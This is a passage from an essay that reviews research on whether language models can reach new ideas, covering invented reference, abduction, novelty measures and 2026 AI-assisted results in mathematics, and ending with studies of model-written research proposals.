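The second half of Lederman and Mahowald's paper challenges the comparison of a language model to a library. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and describe them truthfully. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, yet presumably nobody had used it for him before. In a harder version, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters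 and names its parts, so that neither the names nor the things they refer to existed beforehand. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to succeed at this and considered what success would imply, but they left proper tests to others.

If only people can supply reference, some person must have given "Marion Starlight" hers. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The people who rate answers in post-training.** But models that never had such training seem able to do the task too.
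- **The developers.** But the same model, built for some other purpose, would produce the same text, and it would be odd if that text meant nothing.
- **The user.** But a random process could happen to generate the same request with no user behind it.
- **The reader.** They find this the most promising option, though it has trouble explaining why the same words in windblown sand would mean nothing.

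A simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationists in the philosophy of mind hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, so they count the success of this explanation as evidence that the model has some beliefs or intentions.

The appeal to the user seems stronger than Lederman and Mahowald allow, because nearly every real conversation has a user who wants the invented name to refer to someone. And even a model that means Robespierre by "Marion Starlight" has only given a new name to a man people have written a great deal about. Lederman and Mahowald themselves point out that rabbits and spiders have beliefs and desires. Their case weakens the idea that every reference in a model's output goes back to a human one, but a new answer to the promise question would need a new reason, which is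 much more than a new name.

### The experts who ruled out flight

Felin and Holweg, who teach in business schools, would accept much of the argument so far. They think the term "stochastic parrot" underestimates language models, and they allow that models produce new sentences and some new analogies. But they deny that a model can arrive at new knowledge, except by chance. In their view, a model is a very general translation machine that turns one way of saying something into another.

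In one thought experiment, a language model in 1633 is trained on everything people had written by then. Nearly all of that text put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model would call Galileo deluded. It would be more likely to endorse the astronomer Tycho Brahe's astrology, which was popular among educated people. Both men's beliefs would look unsupported, and the model would have no way to tell that Galileo's was true and Brahe's was false.

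Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte noted that no flying bird weighed more than about 50 pounds and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. The astronomer Simon Newcomb and the physicist Lord Kelvin also dismissed the idea. Otto Lilienthal died in a glider in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. A system that matched its beliefs to the data and the experts would have reached the same conclusion as Kelvin. The Wrights believed in something the evidence did not yet support, which Felin and Holweg call a data-belief asymmetry. That belief led them to divide the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and to build a wind tunnel that gave them data nobody else had.

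This argument has several flaws when applied to all language models. The 1633 model answers by counting how often people have said something. But pretraining teaches a model the minority's arguments as well as the majority's, and later training can reward it for reasoning that leads to correct results. Researchers have begun to test whether such a model can recognise the better argument when the worse one is more common, using models trained only on text from before 1900. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) warns that stressing how differently machines and people think may lead people to underestimate what machines can do, as the parrot metaphor did.

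The evidence against flight was also weaker than the experts' confidence suggested. LeConte had found a correlation between weight and flight in birds, which is weak evidence about machines with different wings and engines. By the time Newcomb was writing, Lilienthal had made many glides, each carrying a man far heavier than 50 pounds. The Wrights studied Lilienthal's records and corrected his figures for lift. They seem to have picked out the relevant data rather than ignored the data, and a good reader might have done the same.

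Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the example opportunistically. For every inventor like the Wrights, there were presumably many others whose beliefs also went beyond the evidence but who were wrong. A machine that favored lone dissenters over experts would be right about flight but wrong in many other cases.

A person can also test an idea without believing it. Suppose a season of wind-tunnel experiments costs 1,000 dollars and a working aeroplane would be worth a million (both figures are invented). Anyone who thinks the chance of success is better than one in a thousand should run the experiments. A model that was 99 per cent sure Kelvin was right should still recommend them. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by a person's willingness to act on it, but that willingness depends on the stakes as well as the odds.

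The wind tunnel is the part of their case that holds up. Building one produces information that was in no library, and by the data-processing inequality, a system confined to old text cannot do the same. A similar limit applies to human questions. Mill thought that societies learn how to live partly from people who try unusual ways of living. A model can suggest that friends raise their children together, but it cannot find out what that is like. It can still learn from people who try it, as most readers of Mill do.

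### The leap to a new hypothesis

Two papers from 2026 try to identify the step a language model cannot take. Both use the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Someone who knows that rain wets the pavement, and that it has rained, can deduce that the pavement is wet. Someone who has seen wet pavements on many rainy days can infer by induction the general rule that rain wets the pavement. Someone who sees a wet pavement and supposes that it rained is using abduction, the inference to a cause or a new rule that would explain an observation.

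In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, grants that language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but argues that they lack the kind of abduction that led Einstein to general relativity. He stresses that Newton's theory of gravity had very little wrong with it. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would therefore have had almost no error to reduce. On Zahavy's account, Einstein started by imagining physical sensations. A person falling from a roof would feel no gravity, while a person in an accelerating lift in deep space would feel as if there were some, so Einstein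 took gravity and acceleration to be equivalent. Zahavy thinks a model given that principle and Einstein's other assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, but could not have come up with the principle. As a remedy, he proposes simulated worlds in which an AI system could intervene.

The first of two replies is that Einstein did have something to correct. Newton's force acted instantly at a distance, which conflicted with the newer field theories of electromagnetism. Zahavy accepts that an AI system might notice such contradictions in the scientific literature, but objects that noticing one is different from knowing which assumption to replace. That is true, but noticing one can still give a system a reason to look for a new theory even when the old one fits the data. The exact match between inertial and gravitational mass was another clue, because Newton's theory didn't explain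 it.

The second part concerns the claim that the leap has to start in bodily sensation. In a public response, Zheng-Xin pointed out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route from special relativity and quantum field theory, without imagining a falling observer. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026), by Michael Farmer, accepts that most scientific abduction may need a body that senses and acts, but makes an exception for recognising that two separately developed structures are the same. Noticing that gravitational and inertial mass are one quantity may be a case of this. Both replies undermine the claim about sensation, but neither shows that a model would have found general relativity in 1907, since Feynman already knew the theory he was trying to reach.

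Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, agree that embodiment is not the missing ingredient, and propose another. Their example is Max Planck, who suggested in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency of the radiation and h is a constant. Classical physics implied that a hot body should emit infinite energy at high frequencies. Balani and Panda argue that Planck gave up a basic assumption because this error was too costly to live with, and that a system can produce a really new axiom only if its errors cost it something:

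∂E_cost / ∂ε > 0

Here ε is the size of the error and E_cost is the energy the operation uses. A language model with fixed internal numbers uses no more energy to write a false sentence than a true one, so on their criterion it cannot make the leap. They cite experiments by Ahmed Gamal Eldin in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered every familiar physics problem but only 17 per cent of those that required extrapolation. The entropy of its output, a measure of how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens, was almost the same for both kinds of problem.

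Those results show that the model's confidence did not fall when a task was beyond its ability. This is a real calibration fault, but Balani and Panda acknowledge that fixing it might not change the quality of a model's hypotheses, and they have not tested their predictions.

The paper proves that a model's output entropy depends only on its internal numbers, its temperature setting and the input text, and infers that the entropy is independent of whether that text calls for extrapolation. The inference fails because whether a text calls for extrapolation is partly a feature of the text. A letter's length depends only on the letter, yet it can vary with the language the letter is written in. Output entropy can likewise vary with whether the input calls for extrapolation.

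A model's mistakes may also have consequences for the model. During pretraining, a worse prediction brings a larger penalty and usually a larger correction. A model that runs a program and tries again after it fails uses more electricity than one whose program works the first time. Both consequences depend on something detecting the error, as Planck's discomfort did.

Balani and Panda's history is also doubtful. Planck published his radiation formula in October 1900 in response to new measurements showing that the accepted law failed at long wavelengths. The phrase "ultraviolet catastrophe" dates from 1911. After publishing the formula, he spent some weeks looking for assumptions from which it would follow, and arrived at E = hν. Each candidate assumption in such a search can be tested by whether it yields the formula, which makes the task more promising for a machine than it appears in their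 account.

The record so far gives the sceptics some support. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. It gives AI examples of the first two, including formulas that language models derived for particle collisions, but has only a question mark for the third. Very few physicists have invented a framework either, and the paper attributes the wider trend in AI physics towards prediction without explanation partly to researchers' choices and incentives.

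The leap may also be several different abilities. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) reports Saldaña-Ulloa's conjecture that, once the rest of discovery is broken down into separate operations, what remains is retracting axioms, or giving up something everyone had taken as given. This idea applies to human questions more easily than the examples of falling observers or radiating bodies do. For example, someone who came to think that promises to the dead weaken with time would have to give up the idea that only the person who received a promise can end it.

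Balani and Panda confine their criterion to the physical sciences. It would be hard to apply to human questions, because it measures error as the distance from a correct answer and they have no agreed one. Zahavy also limits his proposed remedy to the physical sciences, but he thinks every field needs the leap, and he mentions the "objective anger" behind Marx's account of capital as an intuition that came before the theory. If new moral ideas start in anger or suffering, a model has to get its starting points from people who felt them. It could still develop such an idea in ways those people had not, as Swanson did with other people's findings about blood.

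## Recombination, novelty and the discoveries in mathematics

A recombination can be new, as Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis was, but "new" has more than one meaning. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. If a schoolgirl works out why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, her idea is psychologically creative but not historically creative, because Greek geometers had the proof more than two thousand years ago.

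Boden also described three ways of arriving at a new idea. A thinker can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Swanson did. A thinker can also explore a space of ideas, such as the fugue or Euclidean geometry, by finding things its rules allow but nobody has tried, or transform the space by changing one of its rules. Boden's example of transformation is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed in 1865 that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Chemists had assumed that carbon atoms form open chains, and they could not have found the ring by exploring within that assumption.

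People who complain that models "only recombine" presumably mean that models can combine existing ideas but can't change the rules that limit which ideas people consider. It is hard to separate the two. Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring could be seen as breaking the rule that carbon atoms form open chains. But chemists already knew what a ring was, so one could also say that he combined two familiar ideas, the ring and the carbon chain. Whether an idea breaks a rule depends on which rules we think earlier thinkers were following.

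### Eight trillion combinations

Even if models do nothing but combine, they have a lot to choose from. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) is a test in which a model must write a few sentences on a random topic while using several randomly chosen skills, such as metaphor, a red herring or a particular form of logical inference. The argument behind it is a piece of counting. From a list of 1,000 skills, the number of ways to choose five is

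1,000! / (5! × 995!) ≈ 8.25 × 10^12

or about 8 trillion. If each combination needed its own passage of 50 words, a text that showed them all would run to about 400 trillion words. That is some thirty times the 13 trillion words that Felin and Holweg estimate for a recent model's training data. A model that does well on random sets of five must therefore be producing combinations it has never seen. Yu and colleagues used a shorter list of roughly a hundred skills, and concluded that GPT-4's results with five skills at a time went beyond what a stochastic parrot could do.

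The counting argument works only for combinations packed into a few sentences. A longer passage that uses 20 skills contains 15,504 different sets of five, so 13 trillion words could contain far more than 8 trillion sets.

New combinations are also easy to produce. A program that draws five words at random from a dictionary will produce one almost every time. GPT-4 did better because its passages made sense, but a sensible paragraph about gardening that contains a metaphor and a red herring may not contain an idea anyone would want. The count refutes the claim that a model can only repeat combinations from its training text, but it doesn't show that a model can pick out which of the 8 trillion are worth having.

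### Comparing output with the training text

When developers publish a model's training text, researchers can measure novelty directly. In the older method, researchers search the training text for every run of, say, ten words in the model's output. The novelty score is the share of runs they don't find. This method counts any paraphrase as new. It also makes nearly all long passages look original, since people rarely write the same thirty words in a row by chance.

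Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared meanings instead. They used a separate network to turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for passages with similar content. The novelty of an output y is then its distance from the closest passage d in the training text C:

novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

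Here φ(y) is the embedding of y, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Raw scores are hard to interpret, so Davydov and colleagues divided each one by the typical score for human writing that the models had not trained on. A result of 1 means the model's text is as close to its training text as that human writing typically is.

They tested SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training text. When a SmolLM model continued a document a person had begun, the result scored about 1. When the models wrote from scratch, they stayed closer to their training text. Correct answers from models trained to follow instructions were more novel than those from the base models.

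The paper's novelty results depend heavily on what it counts as correct, as one of its own examples shows. When the question was what happens if you swallow gum, a base model's answer that it is not harmful scored 4.88, which is very close to the training text. The instruction-trained version's warning of a blocked digestive system scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues count both answers as correct and the warning as more novel. But the reference answer is that gum passes through the body, and blockages are rare, so the warning probably looked novel because it was misleading.

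Embeddings also often place a claim near its denial, because both concern the same subject. This matters for human questions, because a reply that contradicted everything people had written about promises to the dead might score as unoriginal. The measure compares an output with only one passage at a time, so joining two passages counts as new whether the result is Swanson's hypothesis or nonsense. Nobody outside the leading companies can apply either method to those companies' models, because the training text is secret.

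### Facts that no document states

Experimenters can get around the secrecy of training data by training a model on facts they choose. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned a GPT model on the distances between various known cities and a place called "City 50337". No document said which city it was. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about it without writing out any working. In other tasks, models trained on the results of individual coin tosses reported that the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers stated the function that connected them. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

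Later work extended this to patterns in a model's own behaviour. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of choosing the riskier of two options, in text that never described the choices as risk-seeking. When asked about themselves, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. This is closer to moral thinking than finding a city is, because the models put into words the principle behind a set of particular choices.

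Models fail to make some simple inferences. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse was and where that spouse was born. When asked where the person's spouse was born, the models did no better than chance if they had to answer at once, but they succeeded when they could write out their reasoning. A model may therefore have learned both facts needed for a Swanson-style connection and not connect them until something prompts it to reason about them together.

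In all these experiments the researchers knew the answer beforehand, so the models' discoveries were new only to the models. Evidence of historical novelty has to come from problems that nobody had solved, and in 2026 it came from several such problems in mathematics.

### Erdős's unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if we choose its spacing well. On a large grid of whole-number points, a point in the middle has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If we shrink the grid by a factor of √65, all those distances become 1. Larger numbers can be sums of two squares in more ways, so the number of unit distances can grow slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the count is at most n^(1+o(1)),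 where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

OpenAI (2026) reports that it gave a collection of Erdős's problems to an internal model built for general reasoning rather than for mathematics. The model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangements of n points have at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

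In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians explain the proof and give their opinions of it. Points on the grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Number theorists study many larger systems of this kind, called number fields. Erdős in effect kept one field and used more and more prime numbers, while the model fixed the set of primes and used an infinite sequence of larger fields. The same primes split into more factors in each larger field, so there are more ways to combine these factors into numbers of size exactly 1. Each such number gives a direction in which points lie one unit apart.

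Usually this gain would disappear, because the numbers in larger fields tend to be more thinly spread. The proof needs a sequence of fields in which that does not happen. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to construct one, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had since shown how to make infinitely many primes split in it. The step that counts numbers of size 1 resembles an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Alon and colleagues identify the use of ever larger fields for this problem as the new part.

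Nearly all the experts had believed Erdős's conjecture. Timothy Gowers had thought about it a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Jacob Tsimerman looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size and made no progress. He had considered letting the fields grow, but that kind of argument is hard to control and often fails. Sawin explains that others were unlikely to try it because the obvious generalisation gives no sign that larger fields would help. It replaces Erdős's field with a single larger one, and the result is exactly his bound whichever field one picks.

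The nine mathematicians don't quite agree on how original the proof was. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the construction was a natural, though far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a similar group of experts would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together a month earlier to look for one, but nobody had a reason to do so. She also points out that looking only at successes like this leaves out all the times AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong.

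Gowers suggests making such judgements more precise by considering the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct a proof. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, since experts without hints could try all 2^k possibilities. The first hint here would be "look for a counterexample". In principle that is a single bit, but it was worth more because hardly anyone thought a counterexample existed. Gowers guesses that the whole series would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which settled a related problem of Erdős's. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation.

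Measuring how far an idea was from the reach of people who knew the subject is more informative than measuring its distance from the nearest existing sentence. By that standard, the disproof was new but not far from what those people could have reached.

It is also a clear counterexample to the premise that a model only rearranges views people already hold, because most people with a view on the matter held the opposite one. The case resembles Felin and Holweg's story of the experts who ruled out flight. A system that simply adopted the majority view would have tried to prove the conjecture, but by Shankar's account, most of the model's written reasoning went into trying to refute it.

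### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns several numbers, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, is that if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, it never sends two distant points to the same place either. Expert opinion on it was probably less settled than on unit distances. It was notorious for published proofs that turned out to be wrong, and some specialists had openly doubted it.

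In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had used the company's model Fable. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from his post. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work that led to the answer.

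The counterexample consists of three polynomials in three variables, and it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who knows some algebra can check it in a few minutes, but finding it was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao calculates that a map of this size would normally have to satisfy about 1,300 equations, with only 120 adjustable coefficients in each polynomial. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

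Tao then shows how one could build the map from familiar parts. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can arise in three ways, depending on which factor is the linear one, so three different inputs give the same output. Neighbouring inputs still give different outputs if the linear factor shares no root with the quadratic. One must then find a three-dimensional slice of this set-up that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. One choice of slice works, and Tao calls this a miracle for which he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

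Students learn to factor polynomials at school, and the test for shared roots is much older than computers. But mathematicians worked out this explanation after they had the answer, so Fable may have reached it differently. The three polynomials were certainly new, but Tao offers no opinion on whether the idea was.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, at an average rate that mathematicians can predict. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that the primes always stay close to this average. In its exact form, it is the conjecture that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line.

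Experts had expected this problem to need something new. As Zador recounts in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao said in March 2026 that solving it would probably take a new type of mathematics, or a link between areas that nobody had connected. In October he still thought the problem was out of reach for AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

The first surprise came that same month, when OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis with many of the same consequences. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected a proof to require new concepts. Number theorists who studied this one found that it instead drew unnoticed connections between existing concepts. One of them, Alexander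 Dunn, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis and of a more general version, both found with Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

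Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein ran it through Lean and a separately written checker, and neither found an error (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument. The hard part is establishing an upper bound on a certain sum over prime numbers. A zero on one side of the critical line would make the sum exceed that bound, so no such zero can exist, and the symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros on the other side. The tools used to establish the bound include Galois representations, automorphic forms and methods from Iwasawa theory, all well established in number theory. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said that the argument drew on most of the number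 theory of the last 50 years.

It is too early to say whether the ideas are new. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes that the proof apparently needed no new kind of mathematics, but few people can tell. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof's length makes it harder to understand, though Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later expected most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary.

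De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people insight, so an unintelligible one isn't a proof. That is a reasonable view of what mathematicians want from proofs, but the theorem is no less true, and a model still did much of the work of establishing it. However, until somebody extracts the ideas from the 17 million lines, nobody can compare them with earlier ideas.

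### Learning from a verifier

A model trained only to predict human text would be unlikely to produce such results. Training against a verifier can take it further because each round strengthens whatever led to accepted answers, and the improved model then moves on to harder problems.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model uses some technique successfully in one attempt out of 1,000. In 5,000 attempts it will succeed about five times, and training on those successes might raise the rate to one in 50. If a harder problem needs two such techniques, and their success rates are independent, the model's chance of solving it rises from one in a million to one in 2,500. After a few rounds of this training, the model can solve problems that it would never have solved before in any practical number of attempts, although no person has shown it a solution.

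Pretraining on human writing still matters, because the verifier can accept correct answers only if the model sometimes produces them. But the verifier does not reward the model for agreeing with people.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people is running out as a source of progress, because the most valuable discoveries lie beyond what people know and so cannot be in the training data. A system that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physics by spirits, and only testing its ideas against the world could have corrected it. Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Chess and Go programs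 had earlier learned in a similar way by playing against themselves.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only brings out ones it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when each had hundreds. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

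| | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 1% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average number solved, one attempt at each | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Average number solved, 500 attempts at each | 1.99 | 1 |

Training has made this model much more reliable on A, but it no longer solves B. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and got a different result. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt.

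The disagreement is partly about words. A base model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write out any proof, including one of the Riemann hypothesis. A machine that typed letters at random would do the same. If an ability would take longer than the age of the universe to appear, training that makes it usable does more than "bring it out". The useful test is whether the model can succeed in a feasible number of attempts, and raising its chance of success from one in a million to one in 2,500 makes that much more likely. The results of Yue and colleagues still point to a real drawback, since a model that concentrates on whatever has worked before may lose some of the variety that could produce a surprising answer.

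Outsiders cannot easily judge how much this training contributed to the three results of 2026. In the Riemann case, Alpöge's guidance mattered, and so did the models' persistence and very wide reading. But all three problems, unlike human questions, allowed a strict check on the answer.

A developer could run the same procedure on the question about promises to a dead friend. The model could easily write 5,000 arguments, but human raters, or a model applying a written standard, would have to choose which to keep. Either might reject a sound argument because its conclusion seems absurd, whereas Lean would have accepted the disproof of Erdős's conjecture even if the result had seemed absurd.

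Silver and Sutton suggest taking rewards from measurable effects in the world, such as heart rate or exam results, with users giving feedback on which measures matter to them. This is a sensible plan for someone who wants to sleep better, but it would prejudge whether to keep a promise to a dead friend. A system that learned from how satisfied people were after keeping or breaking such promises could measure only the satisfaction of the living, so its rewards would exclude the dead friend's interests.

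A computer can strictly check parts of a moral argument. It could confirm, for example, that "promises to the dead weaken with time" follows from a list of stated premises. In mathematics that would settle the question, because mathematicians agree on the axioms. In ethics, a person who finds the conclusion unacceptable can reasonably take the proof as a reason to give up one of the premises, and the computer can't determine which one they should give up.

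De Toffoli and Duede's demand for understanding is also much harder to reject for human questions than in number theory. The organisations behind Lean declared full confidence in the Riemann proof the day after its release, when nobody could yet explain it. But a woman deciding whether to keep a promise to a dead friend would have little reason to trust a moral argument of 17 million lines that no one had read.

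## Studies of new research ideas

Nobody can prove that a research idea is good, as they could prove a theorem, but people can carry it out and see what they learn. They can't test a model's answer to a human question, such as one about promises to the dead, in this way. Researchers have measured how new models' research ideas look to experts, how well they work when tried, and how much they differ from one another. Models have scored well on apparent novelty, but much less well on results and variety.

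### How new the ideas look to experts

The first large test compared a model's research ideas with those of specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 researchers to write one idea each and 79 to review the results. Some did both, so 104 people took part. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or improve factual accuracy.

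A program built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the competing ideas. For each topic, it retrieved related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, discarded near-duplicates, expanded the rest into full proposals and ranked these by comparing them in pairs. Si and colleagues then had a model rewrite all the proposals, human and model, in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to pick out the model's proposals did no better than chance.

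The reviewers rated the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84, on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one observation. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher overall, but those differences could have been due to chance.

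The experts may not have offered their best work. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average the experts ranked their idea in about the top 43 per cent of those they had worked on. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked near the top and bottom, the groups agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

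A more serious problem is that a high novelty score shows only that the reviewers didn't recognise the idea. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that a model's proposal was copied and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' program, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole machine-learning papers.

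In seven of the 50 documents, the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step. In another five, a large part of the method came from two or three earlier papers. The earlier papers' authors confirmed all 12 cases, 24 per cent of the total. The figure rises to 36 per cent if we include cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach them. The experts judged only two documents to be completely original.

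One of the copied proposals was among the examples Si and colleagues published. It proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which was a 2023 paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" under a new name. The rest of the method matched too. The earlier reviewers had missed the copying, and so had the program's automatic check, which removed only about 1 per cent of proposals. Gupta and Pruthi tested that kind of check by having GPT-4o write 480 proposals, each copied from a single paper. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the check caught 51 per cent.

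Nobody searched the experts' proposals for copying in the same way, so the study has no human comparison. Telling people to assume copying may also lead them to overestimate it, and the supposed sources' own authors did lower four of the scores by two points or more. The five mixed cases are not clearly failures of originality, since Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis also joined parts from earlier papers and was still new. The seven direct matches are harder to defend as original. The model may have worked the methods out again instead of remembering them, but they would then be at most psychologically creative, in Boden's terms.

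### What happened when people tried the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the 2024 study. They assigned each researcher one idea at random, without saying where it came from; 24 of the ideas came from the model and 19 from experts. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, scored the papers.

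| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, as proposals | Experts' ideas, once tried | Model's ideas, as proposals | Model's ideas, once tried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher at first, but their scores then fell significantly more than the experts' on all four measures. They ended up below the experts' ideas on every measure, though with only 43 projects this final difference could be due to chance.

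This is partly because reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, and they noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs that the earlier reviewers had overlooked. For six of the model's ideas, the researchers replaced the proposed human evaluation with cheaper automatic scoring, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusion. The researchers spent less time on the model's ideas than on the experts' (94 hours against 113), although reviewers rated the two sets of projects about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea.

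The way the program chose its ideas may also have contributed. It wrote thousands and kept those a model ranked highest, while each expert submitted one. Picking the most promising-looking of many ideas favours those that look better than they are, so the model's ideas could disappoint more than the experts' even if its typical idea was just as sound.

The fall in novelty scores is odd, because whether anyone has had an idea before doesn't depend on whether it works. The model's ideas lost a full point, while the experts' ideas lost almost nothing. The original reviewers probably based their novelty scores at least partly on how fresh a proposal sounded. In general, a proposal's first scores were a poor guide to its later ones. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes one response, a system that carries out hundreds of model-written ideas in parallel and uses the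 experimental results as feedback.

### Choosing between proposals

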